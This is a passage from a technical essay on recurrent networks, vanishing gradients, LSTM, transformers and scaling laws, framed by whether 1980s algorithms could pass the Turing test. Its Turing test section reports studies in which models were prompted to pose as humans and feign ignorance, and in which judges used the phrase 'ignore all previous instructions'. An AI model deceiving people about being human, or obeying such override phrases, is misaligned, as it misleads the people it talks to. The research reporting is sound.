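In his main language experiment, Elman used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He joined them into a stream of 27,354 words and trained the network to predict the next word, going through the text six times. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 outputs, with roughly 32,000 weights. Each word had its own input unit, so the input did not show which words were nouns.

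Exact prediction was impossible because several words could follow any given beginning, so Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each word actually came next. On a scale where 1 means the proportions match perfectly, the average was 0.916. In the hidden units, he found that the network had sorted the words into nouns and verbs, the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into people and animals. He had averaged the states for each word, and a colleague warned that averaging could produce such groups even without learning. Elman repeated the analysis on every individual occurrence, and none was grouped with those of a different word.

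He also replaced "man" with a made-up word, "zog", and ran the new text through the network without further training. The network's internal state for "zog" had the same relationship to its states for the other words as its state for "man" had. Word order alone was enough for the network to place the new word among the others. But the network had no information about what a man was, and one colleague compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

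None of these sentences was long enough to test the network's memory. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) showed that Elman's design could learn a small artificial grammar perfectly. But it failed to learn a slightly harder grammar, in which the second letter of each string determines the second-to-last letter and an unrelated string comes in between. *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* (Hochreiter, 1998) lists the same three researchers' 1989 results, in which an Elman network with 15 hidden units never learned the harder grammar, even after more than 200,000 training strings. It probably failed partly because the error was sent back only one step, and remembering the second letter does not help to predict the third.

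In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Elman moved on to sentences with relative clauses, in which a verb may have to agree with a noun several words earlier. Training failed when the network had its full memory from the start, and succeeded when its memory began small and grew. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported the opposite in 1999, so the benefit of starting small is doubtful, but the two results suggest that success depended heavily on the details of training.

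### What such networks can represent

Defenders of the claim sometimes cite two well-known theorems, both correct, to argue that the old networks must have been powerful enough.

George Cybenko proved the first in 1989. For any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer of S-shaped units matches the function to within that margin for every possible input. If conversations have a maximum length, a program can encode each one as a list of numbers of fixed length, and a network exists that gives the right reply to every one. But the theorem puts no limit on the number of hidden units, so it doesn't rule out that this network would have to be as large as Block's look-up table.

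The second theorem, which Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in the early 1990s, shows that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. So if any program can pass for human, a recurrent network can run it. The proof uses units with a simpler function than the logistic one and stores the machine's entire memory in the digits of their outputs, which requires exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. Real computers round their numbers, so a network of fixed size running on one has only a finite memory. Elman had argued less formally that units with continuous values could in theory remember without limit, but that rounding and the fading of old states prevent this in practice.

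Both theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that backpropagation will find them or how many examples it would need. They support the unlimited-speed reading, which was already easy to defend, but lend little support to the whole-package reading, which depends on training.

### The vanishing gradient

A network with one unit is enough to show the difference between having a solution and finding it. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a single unit that feeds its output x back to itself through a weight w:

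new x = tanh(w × old x + input)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If w is greater than 1 and there is no input, the unit settles at one of two values, one positive and one negative. With w = 1.25, these are about +0.71 and −0.71. The unit can therefore store one bit indefinitely, and small amounts of noise will not change it.

Bengio and colleagues gave the unit a task that required only storing one bit. The first three inputs had to set the sign, and the sign had to be right at the end, after a stretch of noise. In the 20-step version, training rarely worked if the noise was strong or w started too small. They then started w at 1.25, large enough to store the bit, so that training only had to adjust the first few inputs. Training still became extremely difficult as the sequences got longer.

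The error signal fades for the same reason that the memory is reliable. When the unit rests at 0.71, any small disturbance shrinks to about 62 per cent of its size at the next step, so noise dies away. But backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the same factor at each step on the way back. After 20 steps the signal has shrunk to 0.62^20, or about 0.00007, of its original size. Raising w to 2 makes the memory more reliable, but it also lowers the factor to about 0.17, so the error signal shrinks even faster. Bengio and colleagues proved that in larger networks too, if the network stores information by settling into stable states that resist noise, the error signal from later steps to earlier ones shrinks exponentially.

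Researchers call this the vanishing gradient. The gradient is the collection of derivatives that backpropagation calculates. Sepp Hochreiter had analysed the problem in his diploma thesis in Munich in 1991. A factor much closer to 1 also causes trouble over a long enough text. With a factor of 0.9 per word, about 35 per cent of the signal is left after ten words, but only about 0.003 per cent after a hundred. Suppose the judge introduces herself as Pradeep and the network gets her name wrong a hundred words later. Training on that error will change how the network handles the last few words, but will barely change how it handles the introduction.

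Typical 1980s networks started with factors far below 0.9. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25. Hochreiter pointed out that the factor along a single connection is therefore below 1 unless the weight is at least 4. Rumelhart's symmetry-detecting network and NETtalk started with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3, so an unrolled network that started the same way would have factors of at most 0.075. After ten steps along a single path, less than a hundred-billionth of the signal would remain. Larger networks have many paths between two points in time, which makes the total larger, but some of the contributions cancel.

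Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem. With a factor of 1.1 per step, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold over a hundred steps, and a single update can ruin the weights. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) calls this the exploding gradient.

### Would a faster computer have fixed it?

A faster computer makes more updates per second, but each update still consists almost entirely of corrections for recent words. A larger learning rate doesn't change this because, as Hochreiter noted, it magnifies the recent and distant signals by the same factor.

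As a rough estimate, a computer a million times faster would extend the network's reach by about 131 steps if each step multiplied the signal by 0.9, and by about 20 steps if each multiplied it by 0.5. This generously assumes that a signal a million times weaker needs only a million times more training. Rounding makes the problem worse, because a computer that stores numbers to seven digits loses a contribution a billion times smaller than the number it is adding to.

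Hochreiter also reported an experiment that comes close to testing the question. The network trained on just two sequences. Each began with a different symbol, continued with the same filler, and ended by repeating its first symbol, which the network had to predict. With a delay of four steps before the repeated symbol, one standard method of training recurrent networks succeeded in up to 78 per cent of trials, after about a million sequences, but with a delay of ten it never succeeded in five million. Backpropagation through an unrolled network also failed after five million sequences when the delay was a hundred steps. LSTM, a newer design, learned the hundred-step task every time after about 5,040 sequences, roughly a thousandth as many. Hochreiter had helped to invent LSTM, so he was not a neutral judge, but the gap is very large.

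Faster computers might have partly overcome the problem of vanishing gradients. Bengio and colleagues described training as increasingly inefficient rather than impossible, and said that it helps a lot to begin with short sequences where the task allows. They also tried simulated annealing, a method from 1983 that makes random changes to the weights and usually keeps the ones that reduce the error. It doesn't use gradients, so it avoids the problem. It did well on all three of their test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods, a shortcoming that a faster computer fixes. The largest of those networks had only 25 weights, though, and random search becomes much harder as the number of weights grows. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* reported that guessing weights at random solved some published test problems faster than the algorithms those problems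 were meant to promote. This was probably more because the problems were easy than because guessing is a good method.

Later evidence suggests that the old networks did not need a new design. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, showed in his doctoral thesis that gradient descent could train recurrent networks on problems with long-term dependencies if the random starting weights were well chosen and the program used momentum. With momentum, each update carries over part of the previous one, and the 1986 letter includes a simple version of this method. *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes another small fix, which makes some hidden units change slowly by keeping the weights that carry their state forward close to 1.

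Hinton's list of mistakes already included badly chosen starting weights. Choosing better ones is a much smaller change than designing a new kind of network, and it might have let a fast computer get a lot further with the old design. Finding out how much further would take experiments with large recurrent networks on real text.

### LSTM

Long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in full in 1997, deals with the shrinking factor directly. Besides its ordinary units, the network has memory cells. An ordinary recurrent unit recalculates its state at every step, while a cell keeps its old value and adds to it:

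new cell value = old cell value + input gate × candidate value

output = output gate × f(new cell value)

A gate is a unit whose output lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to open or close it. When the input gate is near 0, new words barely change the value stored in the cell. When the output gate is near 0, the stored value barely affects the rest of the network. A network might open the input gate when the judge gives her name, keep it closed for the next hundred words, and open the output gate when she asks what her name is.

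Because the old value goes into the sum unchanged, an error signal passing back through the cell is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step. It therefore does not shrink, even over a hundred steps. The gates protect the cell from noise, so, unlike Bengio's single unit, it does not need to shrink disturbances to be reliable. A few years later, researchers added a third gate, the forget gate, which multiplies the old value and lets the network clear a cell whose contents are no longer useful. The error signal is then again multiplied by a factor below 1, but the network can learn to keep that factor very close to 1 for as long as the information matters.

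LSTM came too late to be a 1980s algorithm, but a 1980s computer could have run it. The network that learned the hundred-step task had 10,504 weights, fewer than NETtalk. At the speed of NETtalk's VAX, about two symbols per second, training on its 5,040 sequences would have taken about three days. The older method failed after five million sequences, which would have taken eight years at that speed.

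## Do machines pass for human today, and how much of their design dates from the 1980s?

Several large language models now pass for human in short typed conversations. These are neural networks that write replies by repeatedly predicting the next token of a text. They use neither Elman's design nor LSTM, but they still learn by backpropagation. Meta has published the design of one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, so we can check how much of it was known in the 1980s.

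### The three-party test

The best evidence comes from experiments at the University of California San Diego by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports on 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a journal article, covers the same games and adds a set of fifteen-minute games.

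Each game took the standard form of the test, with the judge typing messages to a person and a program at once on a split screen. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as judge and as human partner. Jones and Bergen assigned roles and programs at random, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not change them to suit the data. The programs waited longer to reply when the messages were longer, so that their speed would not give them away.

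Every language model received a prompt, a set of written instructions, before the conversation started. The basic prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included recent news and other facts that the participants would know. The persona prompt added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

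The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human.

| Program | Persona prompt | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | – |

A program that judges could not tell from a person would win half its games, but so would any program if the judges were just guessing. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a rule-based script from the 1960s, as a check. ELIZA won far fewer than half its games, so the judges could tell a person from a program when the program was weak enough. Some judges who picked ELIZA as the human explained that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

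Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people. This can happen because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and programs write, and a program can fit their idea of a person better than a person does. The human partners had no instructions about what character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that these partners might have done as well as the model if they too had posed as introverted nineteen-year-olds who use slang.

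Llama's result is less clear. It won 65 per cent of its five-minute games on Prolific but only 45 per cent among the undergraduates, who may have been harder to fool because they could ask each other about campus life. The lower figure is not significantly below half, but with only 108 games the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so Llama could have had a modest disadvantage that the test was too small to detect. Across all its games with the persona, of any length, Llama won 223 out of 398, or 56 per cent.

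Many earlier tests were easier for the machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to only one partner, so an overly trusting judge could answer "human" every time. Older language models did badly when judges could compare them directly with a person. Jones and Bergen cite two such tests, including *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), in which judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

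### Objections to the test

The five-minute games left room for only a few questions, with a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games in which 205 new participants had to keep talking for the full fifteen minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5, which became the third model to pass. The extra time seems to have helped judges recognise ELIZA, but Llama did as well as before.

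In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran even longer games in Finland, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because such models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They gave this reason for 23 of their interim judgements, but only two of those were correct, because the model usually wrote the colloquial answer.

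The length of the Finnish games is somewhat misleading, because judges asked only about five questions each. There were also so few verdicts that judges might be right about two-thirds of the time in a larger test.

A much stricter test is due to settle a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the rules, under which three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. According to Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test*, the final session is in 2029, though the people running the bet can call earlier ones. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about this bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, has shown an 85 per cent chance that a computer will pass.

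The judges in these experiments were also amateurs. In a discussion of the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one commenter said they had tried the public version of the test and identified the program with two questions. The first was "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The program answered eight, and gave the same answer when asked whether it was sure. The human partner correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled by the second question. Another commenter replied that Turing had specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, and that the models had met that standard.

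Studies disagree on whether experienced judges do better. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at recognising them. Jones and Bergen found that such knowledge had no consistent effect. Their judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. A judge who shares a demanding experience with the human partner may therefore be hard to fool.

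The transcripts contain clues that software can detect but human judges miss. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, identified the human in 89.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.9 per cent for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.6 per cent for the original human judges. The automatic judges may have had an advantage, because some are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on those models' writing. These results do not affect whether the models pass a Turing test, which depends on what human judges can tell.

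Other kinds of conversation have given mixed results:

- Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats, and found that participants sometimes mistook the models for people.
- In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73 per cent of the time.
- Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had a program imitate one of the researchers in chats with people who knew him or her. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily be chance.

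A more serious objection is that the people who wrote the persona prompt may have done the difficult part. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell from 73 to 36 per cent and Llama from 56 to 38. The prompt printed in Jones and Bergen's preprint has the model feign ignorance, and judges who picked a partner as human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions from someone, and that stylistic tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with.

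In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concedes that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish test suggests that newer models are better at this. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to write the prompt, which called for short, casual answers without lists and with occasional hesitation and forgetfulness. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model.

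Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama fulfilled Turing's forecast that judges would identify the human correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges were right 64 per cent of the time with GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent with Llama.

Passing the test may also be weak evidence of intelligence. Jones and Bergen mostly accept this and suggest that the test measures how humanlike a program seems. That is enough here, because the claim about 1980s algorithms is only about conversation.

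### Attention and the transformer

Llama 3.1 405B is a transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. The transformer relies on attention, which lets it draw directly on any earlier part of a text. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks for translation, but the transformer uses it without recurrence.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The part of the network that carries out attention is called a head. It multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned weights to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position offers, and the value is the information itself.

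To update one position, the head compares its query with the key of every position up to that point. It multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, d, which stops longer vectors from producing larger scores:

score = (query · key) / √d

It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all the positions)

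Finally, it multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the judge tells the program that her name is Pradeep and later asks it what her name is. When the program is about to produce the name, one head's query might score 4 against the key for "Pradeep", 1 against the keys for two other words and 0 against a third. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, so "Pradeep" gets 54.6/61.0, or about 89 per cent of the weight. The result consists mostly of the information stored at "Pradeep", even if the judge gave her name twenty messages earlier. The scores depend on the three tables of weights, which the network learns by backpropagation, without anyone writing rules for them.

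An Elman network would have to preserve the name through a change of state at every word in between, and the error signal would have to pass back through all those changes. Attention connects the two positions in one step, however far apart they are, so the signal does not fade with distance. The computer can also process all the positions of a training text at once, because it already has every word. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and a text of 8,000 tokens needs about 32 million for each head.

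After attention combines information from different positions, each position's vector goes separately through an ordinary network with one hidden layer, much like those of 1986. These two steps make up one transformer layer. Llama has 126 layers, each with 128 attention heads.

So many layers would bring back the vanishing gradient, this time because of the network's depth. Residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015 for recognising images, largely prevent this. Each step adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

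output = input + f(input)

The error signal can therefore pass back through the addition without shrinking, as it does in an LSTM memory cell. Normalisation also helps by rescaling the numbers entering each step to a standard size, so they do not grow or shrink from layer to layer.

### The age of Llama's parts

Sorting the main parts of Llama by date gives the following list. Some dates are approximate, because several of these ideas had forerunners.

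| Part | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error | 1847 |
| Next-word prediction | Uses the next word of any text as the correct answer | 1940s |
| Backpropagation | Works out how each weight affects the error | 1970s, popular from 1986 |
| Hidden layers with learned vectors | Build up useful descriptions of the input | 1986 |
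| Attention | Draws on any earlier position directly | 2014 |
| Adam optimiser | Adjusts the step size for each weight | 2014 |
| Residual connections | Carry the error signal through many layers | 2015 |
| Subword tokens | Split rare words into pieces | 2015, from a 1994 compression method |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps numbers at a standard size | 2016, simplified in 2019 |
| Transformer | Uses attention in place of recurrence | 2017 |
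| Training on human preferences | Makes replies that people like more probable | 2017 |

Llama's basic training procedure is old. Like Elman's network, Llama reads text, predicts what comes next and corrects its weights by backpropagation. Judging by the dimensions that Meta published, about four-fifths of its 405 billion weights are also in a familiar kind of network, the ordinary kind with one hidden layer, although these use a newer non-linearity. Attention accounts for less than a fifth of the weights, but it is more important than that share suggests, because without it those ordinary networks would process every token in isolation.

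Some of the newer parts improve on what researchers had in the 1980s. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, combines momentum, already present in the 1986 letter, with a separate step size for each weight, which is larger for weights whose gradients are usually small. Llama can assemble almost any name from its roughly 128,000 subword tokens, whereas a network with one input unit per word cannot read a name outside its vocabulary. This problem did not arise for Elman's network because its vocabulary had only 29 words.

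Training on human preferences is a bigger departure from 1980s methods. A network that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because text often contains lists of them. Meta therefore trained Llama further on examples of good replies. People also compared pairs of the model's replies, and more training made the kind they preferred more probable. Backpropagation is still used to adjust the weights, but the training data now includes people's judgments of the model's own replies.

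A researcher from 1989 could probably have understood all of these additions within a few days. Most take only a few lines of code. Computers of the time could do every kind of arithmetic the additions need, but not in the amount required.

### Llama on a Cray-2

Training a network like Llama takes about six operations per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes a multiplication and an addition, and backpropagation takes about four more. Meta trained the 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is

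6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Cray-2 of 1985, the fastest supercomputer of its day, could do at most about 1.9 × 10^9 FLOP per second. At that speed, Llama's training would take 2 × 10^16 seconds, or about 630 million years, even if the machine always ran at its peak and never had to wait for data. But its memory held about two gigabytes, while Llama's weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

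Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 8.1 × 10^11 in total, which the Cray-2 could do in about seven minutes. With Llama's weights and enough memory, it could have written a twenty-token reply in under two and a half hours, after spending about seven minutes reading each token of the prompt and the judge's messages. It could therefore have met McCarthy's challenge to demonstrate a brute-force solution slowly, at about the pace of an exchange of letters. But nobody had the weights, and training the model on a Cray-2 would have taken hundreds of millions of years.

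Llama's success is good evidence for the learning-rule reading, at least for conversations of up to fifteen minutes with ordinary judges. Backpropagation could train a model to talk like a person, given a newer design and enough text and computing power. The result doesn't show whether an older design would have done as well with the same resources, or which of the newer parts Llama needed. An Elman network trained on the same text with the same amount of computation might have come close or failed completely.

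## What happens when older network designs are trained with modern computing power?

Nobody has trained an Elman network on anything like Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens. But researchers have trained other old networks with more computing power, as well as networks that combine old and new parts. The results depend heavily on the task and on how much of the old design the researchers kept.

### Old networks on new machines

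The best evidence for the whole-package reading comes from a study of handwritten digit recognition. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained ordinary networks of S-shaped units with plain backpropagation, much as people had in the 1980s. They used a graphics processor, a chip that does many similar calculations at once, which ran the training about 40 times faster than a standard processor. Their program kept making new examples by slightly distorting the training images. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, which beat the published results of the time. Hinton later listed the S-shaped units among the mistakes of 1986, but they did little harm here.

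In Andrej Karpathy's 2022 experiment, a faster computer greatly shortened an old network's training time but did little to improve its accuracy. He rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read digits from postal codes. The original training took three days on a workstation, while his took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The rebuilt network misread about 4 per cent of the test digits, compared with 5 per cent for the original. Newer training methods lowered this to about 1.6 per cent without making the network bigger, and seven times as many training images lowered it further, to about 1.25 per cent.

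Text was harder. In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton trained a recurrent network to predict text one character at a time, which took five days on eight graphics processors. When they gave it the words "The meaning of life is", it continued "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". It had learned to spell, close brackets and produce short stretches of grammatical English, but the sentences made little sense. The researchers had also gone beyond 1980s methods by adding connections that let each character change how the network updated its state, and by using a new training method to cope with the vanishing gradient.

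### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A single comparison between an old network and a new one can mislead, because the gap may grow or shrink as both get more computing power. Researchers therefore train networks of increasing size and see how the results change. They usually measure the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

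In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of transformers falls along a smooth curve as training compute increases, over a range of more than a millionfold. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. A common form is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and E is the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers choose A and α to fit their results. A larger α means extra compute reduces the loss faster.

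The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same loss. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP and a new one needs 10^18, the gain is 100. The gain is the same at every scale if both methods have the same α, but it grows with scale if the new method has a larger α, so a small experiment can make a major improvement look minor.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs that had the same number of weights. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving within the first hundred tokens, while the transformers' predictions kept getting better further into the text.

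### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this gap most carefully, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights on the same kind of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTMs had a single layer and mostly followed the best practice of 2017, just before the transformer. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tried.

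The fitted curves, after subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, are:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on how much computation each network needs. To halve the avoidable part of its loss, the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much computation, while the transformer needs about 1,700 times as much.

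The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Setting the two formulas equal gives a ratio proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation, so the ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

None of these small models was close to holding a conversation. The two thresholds correspond to perplexities of about 200 and 80.

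If the curves continued to Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 80,000 times as much, to reach the same loss. It would also need more text, which a faster computer would not provide. The models in this experiment trained on 40 tokens per weight. At that ratio, the LSTM would need about 4.5 quadrillion tokens, nearly 300 times Llama's training text.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 80,000. If the true difference between the exponents is a quarter smaller or larger, and the LSTM's measured loss at 10^17 FLOP stays the same, the factor at Llama's scale ranges from about 5,000 to about two million. Gundlach and colleagues did a similar check on their estimate of the total gain from better methods by 2023, most of which comes from replacing the LSTM. Their central figure is 3,360, and changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter gives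 a range of 485 to 35,860.

The curves fit the data closely, but better-tuned LSTMs might have followed a different one. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers. Gundlach's team also sent the error signal back at most 32 tokens when training its LSTMs, a common practice in 2017 that may have limited what the networks could learn about longer passages.

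The LSTMs also had far fewer recurrent weights than total weights. The largest had 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. About 19.3 million of its 20.5 million weights were in the table that turns each token into a list of 384 numbers, which left only about 1.2 million for the recurrent part. An estimate for a network of Llama's size is therefore based on networks whose recurrent parts were hundreds of thousands of times smaller than Llama.

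Gradient descent with momentum, a training method from the 1980s, still worked well when Gundlach and colleagues used it to train a small transformer. Training took 1.67 times as much computation as with the modern optimiser AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the disadvantage did not seem to grow with scale. Training was also less stable and worked only with carefully chosen settings. This supports the learning-rule reading, since the old way of adjusting weights raised the computation needed by less than a factor of two, while the older network design raised it far more.

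### Why recurrent networks run one step at a time

Recurrent networks also make poor use of parallel computers, a disadvantage that counting FLOP leaves out. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) calls Elman's network, the LSTM and similar designs nonlinear recurrent networks. In these networks, each state depends on the one before, so a layer needs 2,048 steps in a row to read 2,048 tokens. A transformer in training can read them all at once.

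A parallel computer can partly make up for this by training on many passages at once, processing the first word of each, then the second, and so on. But each step is a small calculation, and the chip may spend much of its time moving the state in and out of memory between steps.

The chain is easy to break if the update is linear, meaning that it only multiplies the old state by something and adds something else. Take two steps in a row:

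state 1 = a₁ × state 0 + b₁

state 2 = a₂ × state 1 + b₂

Substituting the first into the second gives

state 2 = (a₂a₁) × state 0 + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

This is another step of the same form, so the computer can merge two steps into one without knowing state 0. It can merge all the neighbouring pairs at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, covering 2,048 steps after 11 rounds. This method is called parallel reduction, and newer recurrent networks such as Mamba2 have linear updates so that they can use it. An Elman network can't use it because it puts every total through an S-shaped curve, and two such curves in a row do not simplify into one.

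### Guessing all the states at once

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a way to use parallel reduction on nonlinear networks at the scale of language models. They treat the whole sequence as one large set of equations, with every state an unknown, and solve it by Newton's method. The method starts with a guess for every state. It then replaces each curve with its tangent line at the guess, solves the resulting linear problem by parallel reduction, and uses the answer as the next guess.

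A network with one unit is enough to show this. Suppose its rule is

new state = tanh(0.5 × old state + input)

and it starts at zero and receives the inputs 1, 0 and 0. Working through the steps in order gives 0.7616, 0.3634 and 0.1797. Newton's method begins by working out each state as if the one before it were zero, which the computer can do for all of them at once. This gives 0.7616, 0 and 0.

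The rule applied to 0.7616 gives 0.3634, so the second guess is too low by that amount. At the current guess, the third state rises by 0.5 for every 1 that the second rises, so the method adds 0.1817 to the third. The new guesses are 0.7616, 0.3634 and 0.1817. The third is still 0.002 too high because the method approximates a curve with a straight line, and another round corrects it to 0.1797.

With a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the method always reaches the right answer within 2,048 rounds, but running that many would save no time. Danieli and colleagues found that three rounds were enough for the networks they tested. Each round has 11 merges, so the computer goes through 33 stages instead of 2,048 steps. It does more arithmetic in total, but finished up to 665 times faster than when running the same network step by step.

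Large layers make the slopes difficult to compute with. If a layer has 4,096 units and each affects all the others at the next step, every token needs a table of about 17 million slopes, and merging two steps requires multiplying two such tables. Danieli and colleagues avoid this by letting each unit's previous state affect only that unit. This shrinks the table to 4,096 numbers for the GRU, a 2014 design similar to the LSTM but simpler, and to a few times that for the LSTM.

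This is a large change to the old design. In Elman's main language experiment, 22,500 of the network's roughly 32,000 weights connected the 150 hidden units' previous states back to those units. The same simplification would leave only 150 of those 22,500. The recurrent layer would no longer combine the units' memories, so later layers would have to.

### Results with seven billion weights

Danieli and colleagues trained these simplified LSTMs and GRUs, as well as transformers and Mamba2, on the same text, with models of up to about seven billion weights. The table gives their perplexities, where lower is better.

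| Weights | LSTM | GRU | Transformer | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 18.40 | 18.56 | 17.00 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.90 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.97 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.16 | 9.19 | 9.55 | 8.62 |

The transformer was ahead of the LSTM and GRU at the two smaller sizes and slightly behind them at the two larger ones. The largest LSTM took about 38 per cent longer per training step than the transformer, so it compares less well when training time is considered. It also did not lead on every test. It was about level with the largest transformer at choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, and worse at working out what a pronoun refers to.

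Probably none of these models could hold a convincing conversation. The four largest scored between 23 and 27 per cent on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing gets 25 per cent. Their training, on about 138 billion tokens, took nearly 7,000 times less computation than Llama's. Danieli and colleagues compared perplexities and benchmark scores but did not test how the models chat. The results show that a nonlinear recurrent network can keep up with a transformer at a size that was previously out of reach, but it is unknown whether it would still keep up at Llama's scale.

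### Why the two comparisons disagree

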